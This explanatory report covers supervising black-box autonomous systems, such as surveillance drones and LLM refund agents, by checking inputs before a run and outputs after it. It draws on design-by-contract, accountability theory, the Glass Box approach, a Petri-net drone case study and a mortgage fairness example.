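# Supervising Black-Box Autonomous Systems by Checking Inputs Before and Outputs After They Run

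## Why supervise a system from the outside

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include a surveillance drone that picks its own route and an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools. Such a system is often a black box to the people responsible for it, meaning they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot inspect or follow the logic in between. Supervision from the outside uses only what they can observe. People decide under which conditions the system may start, let it run, compare the results with rules they set beforehand, and change the conditions when they find a fault.

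Supervision from the outside is older than autonomous systems. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the decisions of humans and corporations can be quite opaque too. Societies regulate both with audits, contracts and monitoring. An auditor can check whether a company broke the law by reading its books, without knowing its directors' private thoughts.

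### How a system comes to be closed

Manufacturers often keep their software proprietary, so buyers cannot inspect it. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) treat a military surveillance drone as a black box in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, partly for that reason and partly because the people who must follow the monitoring may lack the technical background to check the drone's internal logic. Some algorithms are also difficult for anyone to explain. Aler Tubella and colleagues add that openness can cost too much and that revealing a system's inputs can breach people's privacy.

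A licence can give access to proprietary code and a course can train an operator, but neither helps when a neural network's own developers cannot trace how it reached a decision.

A supervisor might be able to watch a black-box system while it runs and stop it partway. For their drone, however, Verdiesen and colleagues assume no contact during the flight, because communications may fail, an electronic warfare threat may rule them out, or the operator may be unprepared. When supervisors can neither see inside a system nor reach it while it runs, they can act only before it starts and after it finishes.

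Supervising a system from the outside lets an organisation keep its norms when it replaces the system, because checks on inputs and outputs apply as readily to a neural network as to hand-written rules. However, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that oversight generally requires understanding a system's design, its components and how they interact, as well as its inputs and outputs. The amount of skill needed to supervise from the outside is therefore in dispute.

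### Four steps, then round again

The supervisor oversees the system one run at a time. A run is a single period of operation from launch to finish, such as a flight or an agent's task. For each run, the supervisor sets the conditions, lets the system operate, checks the outputs, and makes revisions.

Before the run, the people responsible write norms, which are checkable rules for what the system or its operator must, may or must not do. The operator is the person or team that prepares and launches the run. Some norms are input criteria, conditions that must hold before the run may start. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds might require that the agent can look up the current refund limits. The operator then launches the run, and a log stores a record of it as the system works. After the run, output checks test whether the results and the recorded behaviour meet the norms. Any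 recorded departure from a norm or from the plan is a deviation. An overseer, a person who judges the runs and can have action taken on them, uses the deviations to change the conditions for the next run.

When runs keep failing the same requirement, Verdiesen and colleagues allow for revising either the system or the requirement. If every run breaks a refund limit, the agent may be faulty or the limit may be unworkable, and the number of breaches does not show which.

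The four-step cycle is a slow feedback loop. A thermostat corrects the temperature of the same room it measures, but this cycle can correct only the next run, not the one in which the fault occurred.

### The contract and its four cases

The practice of checking conditions before and after a system runs comes from software engineering. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package weighs 8 kilograms. Meyer applies the same arrangement to programs, where the caller of a routine must meet a precondition and the routine must then satisfy a postcondition. A broken precondition means there is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition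 means there is one in the routine.

For an autonomous system, a contract pairs an assumption A about the input with a guarantee G about the output. The system only has to satisfy G if A held. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, extend A to the agent's surroundings. In their set notation, every behaviour the agent can produce must lie in G ∪ Ā, where Ā is the set of behaviours for which A fails. In their example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

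Meyer notes that a stronger precondition, here the assumption A, puts a heavier burden on the client and makes the supplier's job easier. If no environment can satisfy an assumption, no system can break the contract, so Xiao and colleagues check that at least one environment could meet each assumption.

Suppose the true refund limit is 200 dollars. The policy service reports 200, and the agent refunds 150. The input and output are both acceptable, and the operator and system have done what the norms required. However, the norms may not have required enough. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that is within budget according to the record, even though the service may have charged extra fees.

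If the service reports 200 and the agent pays back 350, the input was sound but the output was wrong. This suggests that the system is at fault, as with Meyer's faulty routine. An overseer should still check whether A was complete, because an unwritten condition (say, that only one agent deals with a customer at a time) may have failed unnoticed.

Suppose instead that the service reports an outdated limit of 500 and the agent pays back 350. Both the input and the output are unacceptable, but the agent is not at fault under the contract because it kept to the limit it received. The overseer then questions the operator, who may have launched the agent without confirming the limits, or whoever maintains the service. If no norm required the operator to confirm the limits, the norms need a new input criterion. That criterion may still not be enough, because it covers only the moment of launch,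 while the assumption in the scheme of Xiao and colleagues covers the whole sequence of actions. Limits that were current at nine o'clock may be out of date by noon without any mistake by the operator.

With the same outdated limit, the agent might also refund 150 dollars, and nobody would notice anything wrong. A good output after a bad input can be luck, since the next customer may ask for more. It can also mean that the assumption is stricter than the task needs, as in a shop where no claim ever exceeds 150 dollars. One run is not enough to distinguish these cases, but a long series of runs might be.

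Formal verdicts can blur this last distinction. Xiao and colleagues give each finished run one of three values: one if the assumption failed, another if it held but the agent broke the guarantee, and a third if both held. Both runs with the outdated limit get the same value, whatever the agent paid out. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and governing company agents, counts a run as satisfying its contract only when the preconditions hold and the outcome passes. A run on bad input therefore never complies under this definition, but always complies under G ∪ Ā. A company could get two quite different compliance rates from the same logs, depending on which definition it used. It is safer to record A and G separately for every run.

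### Who has to answer

A finding against an operator changes nothing until somebody has to answer for it. Bovens's 2007 article on European governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge that account, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens's actors are people or organisations, so the actor is the operator of a drone or refund agent, or the organisation that deployed it, rather than the system itself. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply pressure. But Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying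 information. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes its logs is transparent but not yet accountable, since no particular forum has to scrutinise them.

One person can be both operator and overseer, but the accountability relationship Bovens describes is then missing unless that person also answers to another forum. In large organisations, by contrast, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can hardly tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Norms that name the person responsible for each check help, because it is then clear who should answer for a skipped check.

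Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also affects future conduct because actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust what they do. The norms themselves also change where necessary. These changes correspond to moving from checking to revising in the four-step cycle.

### Two gaps while the system works

Verdiesen and co-authors drew up the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid of three layers and three phases, to find out where human control over autonomous weapons is missing. The technical layer covers control in the engineering sense, in which a device compares its output with its goal and reduces the difference. The socio-technical layer covers who has the power to influence whose behaviour. In the governance layer, institutions or forums supervise the people involved.

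| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Supervision in advance | Gap: no process of oversight | Review |
| Socio-technical | Control measures set in advance | Gap: no ongoing control | Account of what happened |
| Technical | Input | Feedback loop | Output |

Both gaps are in the middle column. The socio-technical gap follows from autonomy, because a human sets the goal but the system chooses how to reach it, so nobody directs its individual actions. The evidence for the governance gap is weaker. It comes from a literature study that found no process for overseeing a system during deployment, but armed forces may have their own procedures.

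As a remedy, Verdiesen and colleagues propose the Glass Box approach, which Aler Tubella and colleagues introduced in 2019. It turns values such as fairness or privacy into checkable norms for a system's inputs and outputs, then monitors whether the system meets them.

Verdiesen and colleagues place observation in the middle column of the grid, but it doesn't fit there neatly. In their drone procedure, nobody observes anything until the drone has landed, so evidence about the middle phase comes late. They list the inability to see violations or intervene during flight as a limitation of their work.

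### Checking afterwards and stepping in

Evidence that arrives after a system has acted comes too late to stop a refund or turn a drone around. Manheim and Homewood base their distinction between control and oversight on this difference in timing. Control is operational, happens before or while the system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the policy level, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives against future ones. By this division, an input criterion is a form of control and an output check is a form of oversight. People therefore have some control over a system they cannot reach while it runs, but they exercise all of it in advance.

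The distinction can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects bad products. We can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as part of a larger system that includes the line. We can make the same choice with the refund agent. If the shop holds payments until someone has read the log, that person can prevent a loss, but once the money has gone they can only explain it.

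*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word oversight more broadly, to mean monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system, or change the task around it, to prevent future harm. Supervision before and after a run is mostly systemic. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An operator who approves a flight that nobody can call back is close to that position. It seems fair to hold the operator responsible for the checks before launch, but much less fair to hold them responsible for what happens once they can no longer intervene.

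How much a supervisor loses by waiting until a run ends depends on the norm. Xiao and colleagues use one checker both to block an agent's actions live and to grade finished runs. They prove that, where the assumption holds, a finished run fails a prohibition exactly when a live checker would have found the breach during the run. Checking afterwards then misses no breach, but it gives up the chance to block the action. If a duty has no deadline, the supervisor can establish that the agent failed it only when the run ends. For example, if the agent must at some point answer every complaint, one that is unanswered halfway through may still be answered later.

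## A worked case: the autonomous surveillance drone

Verdiesen and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a surveillance flight by an unarmed military drone that has no contact with its operator between take-off and landing. To gather intelligence over an area, the drone needs a map to calculate its flight path and good weather for its camera to record anything. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), takes up the same case and gives an example of such a mission, in which a drone inspects the roads for improvised explosive devices before soldiers set out.

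Although the thesis is about weapons, this drone is unarmed because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an armed scenario. This also makes the case easier to supervise, since people only have to judge where the drone flew and not whether it picked a lawful target.

### Three norms about position

The drone must stay inside its Area of Operation, the area assigned to the mission. It must not cross a Restricted Operating Zone, which is airspace that is off limits to it. It must also avoid the electronic warfare threat, an area where an enemy could jam or disrupt its signals. Verdiesen and colleagues took these norms from the Dutch Ministry of Defence's existing operational rules rather than deriving them from values.

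Since all three norms concern position, a person with a map and a record of the flight can check them all. In the thesis, the norms become requirements for the drone, such as being able to plot waypoints by GPS, and then sets of GPS coordinates that someone can compare with the flight. A norm about the privacy of people in a nearby village would be much harder to turn into coordinates, and Verdiesen and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

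However, the boundary of a jammed area is less stable than that of the Area of Operation, because an enemy chooses where to put the jammer and can move it during the flight. The drone's own side sets the limits of the Area of Operation and can tell the operator if they change.

### Before the flight

The pre-flight procedure draws on conversations with experts at the ministry and on a US Army manual for unmanned aircraft. It runs in this order:

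| Step | What has to hold or happen | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A map is available | Request a map |
| Weather | Conditions suit the mission | Replan the mission |
| Area of Operation | Its boundaries are known | Request the boundaries |
| Restricted Operating Zone | Its boundaries are known | Request the missing information |
| Electronic warfare threat | Its location is known | Request the missing information |
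| Flight path | The route is ready | – |
| Approval | The mission has approval | Resolve the reason for refusal |
| Drone | The operator requests a drone | – |

Verdiesen and colleagues spell out the boundary loop only for the Area of Operation, to illustrate how the criteria work. The other two boundary rows follow the same pattern. After the mission, the drone returns to a pool and is available for another.

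The boundaries come first because the route depends on them. Approval comes after the route so that the person who approves the mission can see where the drone will go. The operator requests a drone last, so a mission still waiting for a map or an approval doesn't tie one up.

Each loop holds the mission back until someone has dealt with the problem, but doesn't cancel it. Fixing a missing map doesn't require changes to the rest of the plan. Replanning because of the weather may change the date or the place, which may also change the results of the other checks.

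### One token through one check

Verdiesen and colleagues wrote the procedure as a set of Coloured Petri Nets. A Petri net is a process diagram that a computer can run. It has places, which stand for states, and transitions, which stand for events. Tokens in the places show how far the process has got. A transition can occur only when the places leading into it hold the tokens it needs. It then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow.

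"Coloured" means that the tokens carry data. *Coloured Petri Nets and CPN Tools for Modelling and Validation* (Jensen, Kristensen and Wells, 2007) describes the language as combining Petri nets with Standard ML, a programming language that supplies the data types. *Drone Swarm Control Model Based on High-Level Petri Nets* presents a separate model for controlling several drones at once, in which the places are stages of a flight and the tokens carry figures such as battery charge and coordinates.

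A simplified version of the Area of Operation check shows how this works. A token represents one mission and is in a place called "weather accepted", with the value "boundaries unknown". The transition that passes the check accepts only a token with the value "boundaries known", so it cannot occur yet, and the mission cannot proceed to the flight. A second transition, "request boundaries", can occur. It removes the token and returns it with the new value when the boundaries arrive. The check can then pass, which moves the token to a place called "Area of Operation checked", where the next check begins.

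Verdiesen and colleagues use roughly this rule throughout: a positive observation adds a token to a state, and a negative one does not. Anyone watching the simulation can therefore see which check a mission is stuck at.

Petri nets also show parallel work well. When a drone lands, a single transition can put one token in front of each of two checks. The checks then run independently, and a later step that needs both results waits for a token from each.

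CPN Tools, the program that runs the nets, can use a random number generator to run simulations automatically. One simulated mission might pass straight through, while another goes round the map loop first. The researchers simulated the procedure around the flight, with the flight itself as a single step in the model.

### Two tests with the same name

The same three criteria appear before and after the flight, but they test different things. For example, the Restricted Operating Zone criterion is met before the flight if the planners know where the zone is, and after the flight if the drone stayed out of it. In contract terms, the first test concerns the assumption and the second concerns the guarantee. A drone can pass the first test and still fail the second by entering a zone whose location the planners knew.

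A debrief report that lists "Restricted Operating Zone: complied" should therefore specify which of the two tests it refers to. Otherwise a reader could mistake proof that the operator had the right coordinates for proof that the drone complied with them.

A third test, between these two, could check whether the planned route stays clear of the boundaries. The route is calculated from the boundaries, so a correct calculation should respect them. But Verdiesen and colleagues describe no separate step that compares the finished route with the boundaries, which leaves the person approving the mission to notice a mistake. Such a step would be easy to add, since the route and the boundaries are both sets of coordinates and can be compared without looking inside the drone.

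No post-flight check corresponds to the pre-flight checks of the map and the weather. The post-flight checks cover where the drone flew, but not what its camera recorded. If clouds moved in after the weather check, the drone could return with useless pictures and still pass every post-flight check. The general framework allows norms on how people treat the data from a flight, but this case includes none.

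### Four possible results

After the drone lands, a person checks by hand whether its flight complied with the three norms and whether it followed the planned path. The two checks can be done in any order, and the results of both go into the debrief report. Each check can pass or fail, so there are four possible results. To see why both checks are necessary, suppose the plan keeps the drone 500 metres from a restricted zone.

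If the drone follows its route and stays out of the zone, the report records that it complied with both the norms and the plan. Recording compliance matters because a report that listed only violations would look the same whether the drone had passed a check or nobody had carried out the check.

Now suppose the drone drifts 200 metres towards the zone. It is still 300 metres away and has broken no norm, but it has departed from its plan. The overseer may decide that this flight did no harm. But the same drift on a route with a margin of only 100 metres would have taken the drone into the zone, so knowing about the deviation helps whoever plans the next mission. Verdiesen and colleagues don't specify how far the drone can stray before the path check counts it as a deviation. No aircraft follows a line exactly, so the people in charge would need to set that distance beforehand.

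A drift of 600 metres puts the drone 100 metres inside the zone, and it fails both checks. The planned route was sound, so supervisors first suspect the drone itself or something that happened in flight, such as strong wind or jamming. The two checks show where the drone left the route but not why. The deviation may have been justified, for example to avoid another aircraft, but supervisors cannot inspect the drone's internal logic to find out.

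The drone can also follow its route perfectly and still break a norm. Suppose somebody extended the zone by a kilometre towards the route after the planners received the coordinates. The drone keeps to its plan and so flies 500 metres inside the zone. The path check passes, and only the norm check can reveal the violation.

To find the cause, the overseer can lay the planned route over the boundaries as the planners knew them. If the route already crossed the zone, the calculation was wrong and the person who approved the mission missed it. If the route was clear, the coordinates were wrong or out of date. Because the drone uses the map to calculate its own flight path, a bad route may be a fault of the black box even if the drone flew exactly as planned.

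The norm check can miss this violation as well. In the thesis, the monitoring coordinates come from requirements that people set before the flight. An evaluator who reuses those coordinates will compare the flight with the old zone and find that the drone passed both checks. To catch the violation, the evaluator needs the boundaries that applied during the flight.

### The debrief report

The model ends with a draft of the debrief report. Comments on violations can provide lessons for the next mission, and the report can support a later review in which someone has to account for what happened. Verdiesen and colleagues do not model that review, so the simulation cannot show whether anyone acts on the report.

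In the thesis, Verdiesen treats the mission debrief as the forum and the drone as the actor whose conduct the forum discusses. This fits poorly with Bovens's definition of accountability, in which actors are people or organisations. A person would need to answer questions at the debrief instead, and the two checks help identify who. It would be the planner and the person who approved the route if the route was bad, or the operator if a sound drone strayed because the operator prepared it badly.

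### A toy example

Verdiesen and colleagues call their model a toy example. It shows that people can set criteria before a flight, check the flight against them afterwards, and build a working simulation of both procedures, all without access to the drone's internal logic. The researchers argue that users need no technical skills to follow this process. They have published the nets, so others can run and change them.

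The model leaves out some steps of real mission planning and evaluation, and it covers only one use. It also skips the Glass Box approach's step of turning values into norms, because the ministry's norms already existed. In 2021 the researchers were setting up an expert panel to fill this gap. The thesis reports a discussion of values with experts, but its drone model still uses the ministry's norms. The case therefore provides evidence about checking norms, but little evidence about how well the approach turns values into norms.

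Verdiesen also did not have time to validate the simulation. The thesis proposes two ways to evaluate it. One is state-space analysis, in which a computer finds every state, or arrangement of tokens, that the net can reach. The result is a graph with a node for each state and an arrow for each event that leads from one state to another. An analyst could use it to check whether a mission can ever fly without approval or get stuck in a state where no further step is possible. Random simulations might miss a rare fault of this kind, but a complete search would find it if the number of states is finite.

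Verdiesen names a suitable program for this, but it requires experience with Java and the Eclipse software platform. For researchers without that experience, the thesis suggests asking experts in military drone deployment whether the model matches real planning and evaluation. The experts could meet as a panel or give their views individually, preferably to a researcher who had no part in the original work.

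The second method cannot really replace the first, because they detect different flaws. A net could have no dead ends but omit a step that every drone squadron takes. Experts could also judge a net correct without noticing that it contains a path around the approval step. Even if the model passed both evaluations, finding out whether the procedure helps real overseers find real violations would require a trial with actual flights, or at least with flight records containing planted violations.

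### Later evaluation and use

No such trial seems to have followed. When Verdiesen defended the thesis in April 2024, TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that the Ministry of Defence was pleased with the topic and that the work was a valuable contribution to discussion of international agreements. The announcement describes criteria programmed in a simulation environment and mentions no plan to use them in operations. It also presents the structure as a way to assess whether an autonomous weapon keeps to its criteria, although the simulated drone was unarmed.

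The closest thing to a later evaluation appears to be a Radboud University master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025). It examined whether the Royal Netherlands Army could apply the Glass Box approach, together with the wider oversight framework to which Verdiesen and colleagues attached it, to lethal autonomous weapons. Schipper analysed three policy documents and interviewed eleven people, including commanders, legal advisers, policymakers and military AI specialists, and found no earlier use of the framework in military practice. The study was not a field test, since the army did not yet have such weapons in full operation and the interviewees largely described what they expected.

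Schipper's conclusions are fairly favourable to norms like the one in the drone case, because observers can judge from outside whether a system stayed within a geographical boundary. Checks on inputs and outputs work well for navigation and some surveillance functions, but much less well for the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. A weapon's ability to meet that duty depends on how reliably it identifies people, and Schipper argues that commanders need evidence of this from thorough testing before they authorise an attack. A record showing that the weapon chose the wrong target comes too late. The toy example's success with three boundaries on a map is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would work for an armed drone.

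Interviewees also described a practical problem with any procedure that starts when the drone lands. If the drone is destroyed, its log may be lost too, so the operator would know that the mission failed but might have no flight path to compare with the plan or the norms. Some suggested sending a second drone to observe the first.

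## Turning values into norms that can be checked

The drone's three norms came ready-made from the ministry's operational rules. Many organisations start with something much vaguer, such as a promise to treat customers fairly, which can't be checked directly against a log. The Glass Box approach turns such promises into checkable norms in its interpretation stage, then checks compliance in its observation stage.

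### From animal welfare to square centimetres

The approach uses a method from Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, for turning a value into norms and then into specific requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes his example of designing housing for hens. The designers start with the value of animal welfare. One norm that serves this value is that each hen should have enough living space. That is still too vague to check, so the designers require at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

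Van de Poel calls this structure a value hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Institute's account of his lecture argues for one more level, just below the value, where the designers decide how to interpret it. If they choose a poor interpretation, careful work on the norms and requirements cannot make up for it. In a hospital's record system, for example, privacy could mean that only authorised staff can open each part of a patient's file. It could also mean that patients control their own information, in which case only the patient would have access by default.

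Aler Tubella and colleagues build the same kind of hierarchy, with as many layers of norms as the case needs. The bottom layer may contain only requirements on the system's inputs and outputs, which makes the method suitable for black boxes.

### Linking the levels

Two relations connect the levels of the hierarchy. One has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which Aler Tubella and colleagues take from the philosopher John Searle. In logical terms, every case of X in that context is also a case of Y. For example, monthly payments below 30% of income might count as affordable in the context of one bank's mortgages. The relation implies nothing about other contexts, so a bank in a country with much higher living costs would need its own definition of affordable.

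The other relation, "X is done for the sake of Y", gives the reason for a requirement. A bank compares payments with income for the sake of affordability, and it cares about affordability for the sake of fairness. Anyone who wants to drop a requirement can then see which norm and which value would lose support.

"Counts as" works in one direction only. If payments below 30% of income count as affordable, a mortgage with payments of 35% may still be affordable for some customers. Failing a requirement therefore doesn't prove that the system violated the value, unless the people who built the hierarchy declared that there is no other way to satisfy that value. They should record whether their list of requirements is complete, because an overseer can't tell from the requirements alone.

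Aler Tubella and Dignum (2019), in *The Glass Box Approach*, formalized the hierarchy using the counts-as relation. Observation shows whether each simple statement at the bottom is true or false. These facts logically determine which norms the system has followed, and the norms determine which values it has followed in each context.

### A mortgage application

Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that decides on mortgages. They distinguish three kinds of fairness. A decision should be fair between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, and over time, so that the bank doesn't drastically change its policy without warning.

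Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two norms for fairness between bank and customer. The first is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the loan is less than 70% of the property's execution value (roughly what a forced sale would bring in), because the bank could then recover its money if the customer stopped paying. The second is that it should grant one if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. They don't specify how the two norms combine. Requiring both makes more sense, because if either were enough, the bank would have to lend to a person with no income who chose a valuable enough house.

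Suppose that Mara, who is 34 and earns $4,000 a month, wants to borrow $195,000 to buy a house with an execution value of $300,000. The loan is 65% of that value. Over 30 years at 5% interest she would pay about $1,047 a month, or 26% of her income. At 7% she would pay about $1,297, or 32%. The bank's decision then has these results:

| Payments as a share of income | Bank's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
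| 26% | Grants the loan | Complies |
| 26% | Refuses | Violates the norm |
| 32% | Grants the loan | Complies |
| 32% | Refuses | Complies |

Only one of the four rows is a violation, because the norm forbids certain refusals but never forbids a loan. Aler Tubella and colleagues intend this, so that the system has some room to make better decisions than the norm alone would produce. For example, a customer with a very high income may have plenty left after spending more than 30% of it on a mortgage. However, a bank would also comply if it lent to people who would have to spend 60% of their income on payments. To protect customers from debts they cannot afford, the bank would need a separate norm that limits lending.

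To treat customers fairly, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that two applicants should get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100, and their loans differ by no more than $5,000. Suppose Jonas, aged 33, earns $3,950 a month and asks for $192,000 towards a similar house. At 7% interest, his payments would also be about 32% of his income. The bank may lend to both applicants or refuse both, but if it lends to Mara and refuses Jonas, it breaks the equal-treatment norm.

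An overseer works upwards from these facts to judge whether the system was fair. The affordability norm held for both customers, since at 32% the bank owed neither of them a loan, but the equal-treatment norm failed. If the bank has declared that its mortgage business is fair only when all three kinds of fairness hold, the overseer concludes that the system was not fair and can use the hierarchy to see where it failed. Jonas's application is enough to check affordability in his case, but the overseer needs data on many applicants from the same period and region to check equal treatment.

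The two norms can also have an unintended consequence when combined, even though each looks sensible alone. If a loan's payments are $1,200 a month, the bank must lend to a customer who earns $4,010 a month, because the payments are just under 30% of that income. A customer who earns $3,950 falls just short, but the equal-treatment norm requires the bank to lend to them too, because the two incomes differ by only $60. A customer who earns $3,860 can then claim the same treatment as the one who earns $3,950. With enough applicants of similar age, the bank ends up having to lend to people who clearly cannot afford the payments.

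Bias can enter through the choice of what makes two customers similar. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a bank that compares customers by expected income over ten years instead of one. This favours people with permanent jobs, since temporary staff can rarely guarantee an income that far ahead.

Fairness can also conflict with privacy. Aler Tubella and colleagues imagine a couple who qualify for a loan but are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of what it is now. If Mara's income fell by that much, her payments at 5% interest would rise from 26% to 35% of it, and the bank would no longer owe her the loan. Should she have to tell the bank about her plans? One possible compromise is to require customers to disclose what they tell the tax agency and nothing more. The bank then calculates "expected income" without some facts that would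 change it. This norm is a deliberate trade-off between fairness and privacy, and a bank that gave privacy more weight might lend more cautiously to make up for the uncertainty.

### Too tight or too loose

The bank sets the interest rate, which helps determine Mara's monthly payments. By quoting her 7% instead of 5%, the bank can push the payments above 30% of her income and avoid its duty to lend. To prevent this, the bank's norms would have to cover the rate as well as the lending decision.

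Aler Tubella and colleagues consider two such norms, though their aim is to keep rates fair, not to close this gap. One caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. The other ties it to the central bank's rate plus 2 percentage points, which this report treats as a cap too.

| Central bank rate | Cap at 1.5 times the rate | Cap at the rate plus 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% |
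| 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 8% | 12% | 10% |

They find that the multiplied cap may work well in usual circumstances but is very difficult to maintain when the central bank's rate falls to zero, because the bank would have to lend at no interest. They suspect that adding 2 points is too loose to guarantee much fairness. But the table shows that the multiplied cap is tighter only when the central bank's rate is below 4%, and looser when the rate is above 4%. A norm that fits well when people write it can therefore become too tight or too loose as conditions change.

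With the central bank's rate at 4%, either cap would help Mara. The bank could charge her at most 6%. At that rate her payments would be about $1,169 a month, or 29% of her income, so the bank would have to lend to her. But it could still charge her 6% and Jonas 4.5%, since both rates are within the cap. A norm that compared each rate with every earlier decision would expose this difference. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider that norm very inefficient, because the bank would first have to work out which customers are similar.

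Norms that are too strict may also rule out decisions that would have served the value, and may stop a system from adapting to new circumstances. When a system's design provides no norms, the people who supervise it have to decide for themselves how strict the norms should be.

An airline case shows how much a reasonable-looking norm can permit. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) discusses Lufthansa's pricing algorithm, which raised fares by up to 30% right after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline but rejected the excuse that an algorithm had acted autonomously. Airlines sell similar seats in price tiers, and the authority's concerns suggest two norms. The airline must fill the cheaper tiers before it opens a more expensive one, and the prices in a tier may not differ by more than 30% from that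 tier's average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

Suppose those averages are 100 euros for the cheapest tier and 130 for the next. Once the cheapest tier is full, the airline may sell the next one for 169 euros, 30% above its average. A passenger who expected to pay 100 euros then pays 69% more, even though the airline has kept to both norms. A regulator who looked only at the 30% figure could easily miss this increase. Whether the norms are too loose depends on what the law is meant to prevent.

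### Norms that somebody can afford to check

Aler Tubella and colleagues adopt two conditions for an enforceable norm from earlier work on software agents. The norm must be verifiable, meaning that a machine can establish whether the system complied, given the necessary time and resources. Checking must also be computationally tractable, meaning that it is fast enough and uses little enough computation to be done at any moment. The 30% affordability norm easily meets both conditions, because the check is one division and one comparison.

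A norm can be easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. If a bank trains a neural network on its recent decisions, the network will tend to treat new customers like similar earlier ones. But it is much harder to confirm that the network's decisions never deviate from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage.

Other norms are hard to verify. Suppose police officers may look up only the personal information they need for an investigation. A computer can record what they looked up but not whether they needed it. The police could require officers to state how each request helps the case, and have a colleague review the statements later. This makes the norm checkable, although the colleague is judging the officers' explanations rather than the need itself.

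If a check is possible but takes a lot of time or computation, supervisors can run it periodically or on a random sample. In the airline case, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that a company might check only the decisions that somebody contests and accept the penalties for any breaches, because checking every decision could slow the system considerably, especially if the checker needs facts about the outside world. This works when customers can see that something is wrong, but Jonas doesn't know that the bank lent to Mara, so he has no reason to complain. For norms like equal treatment, a company would need to check random samples as well.

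### Asking people which values matter

In the mortgage example, the researchers chose fairness and privacy themselves. In practice, somebody has to find out which values matter to the people concerned. Verdiesen's expert panels, still in preparation in 2021, tried to do this for autonomous weapons. Of the 33 experts invited, 14 took part in one of two online sessions and 12 gave usable answers. They included people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, research, policymaking, industry and a non-governmental organisation.

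The participants read about an armed autonomous aircraft that protects soldiers while they clear a road of explosives. The aircraft detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from the soldiers and identifies weapons aimed at them. The participants ranked six options, discussed the values at stake, and ranked the options again. In one option, the aircraft only warns the soldiers. In two it asks permission to fire, and in two it fires by itself. In one option of each pair, facial recognition has also identified the people behind the rock as members of an opponent group with 99% confidence. The sixth option is that none of the others is acceptable.

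Both rankings put the warning first, asking permission next, firing without permission after that, and "none" last. Only the two options for firing without permission swapped places, and the version with facial recognition became the more acceptable. Most participants said they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. This is weak evidence that discussing values changes people's judgements, since a few altered answers could produce such a swap and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion.

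The panels were more useful for identifying relevant values. From a list of sixteen, participants marked eight as relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. They also named missing values, including distinction, necessity and precaution, which are principles of the law of war. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians. A team using only the original list could have written norms for an armed system without including any about civilians.

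The participants also disagreed about what 99% confidence meant. A computer vision expert considered it too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable. If a team turned "reliability" into a requirement of 99% confidence, its members could all accept the requirement but disagree about what it guaranteed. The norms therefore depend partly on who is on the panel. All of the participants were experts, and Verdiesen expected that people without their background might rank the options differently and choose other values.

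The panels identified values but left the norms and requirements for later. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues describe a general weakness of this kind: value hierarchies come with little practical guidance on how to obtain their contents, and often fail to show how values affect each other over time. They developed workshops to address this, using an app that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. If the app sends patients to a doctor too readily, it burdens the health service, and if it waits too long, patients may suffer. Ziegfeld and colleagues therefore look for an acceptable range of behaviour instead of one fixed requirement. They drew their scenarios from a focus group with patients and healthcare professionals, but tried out the workshop for identifying values on only three people from their own institute. There is still little evidence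 about how well any method turns values into norms.

### What staying inside the box guarantees

Aler Tubella and colleagues write at the start of their 2019 paper that if a system's inputs and outputs stay inside the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". Later they write more cautiously that people may say the system adheres to the value in a specific context, and that checking the requirements approximates checking the value.

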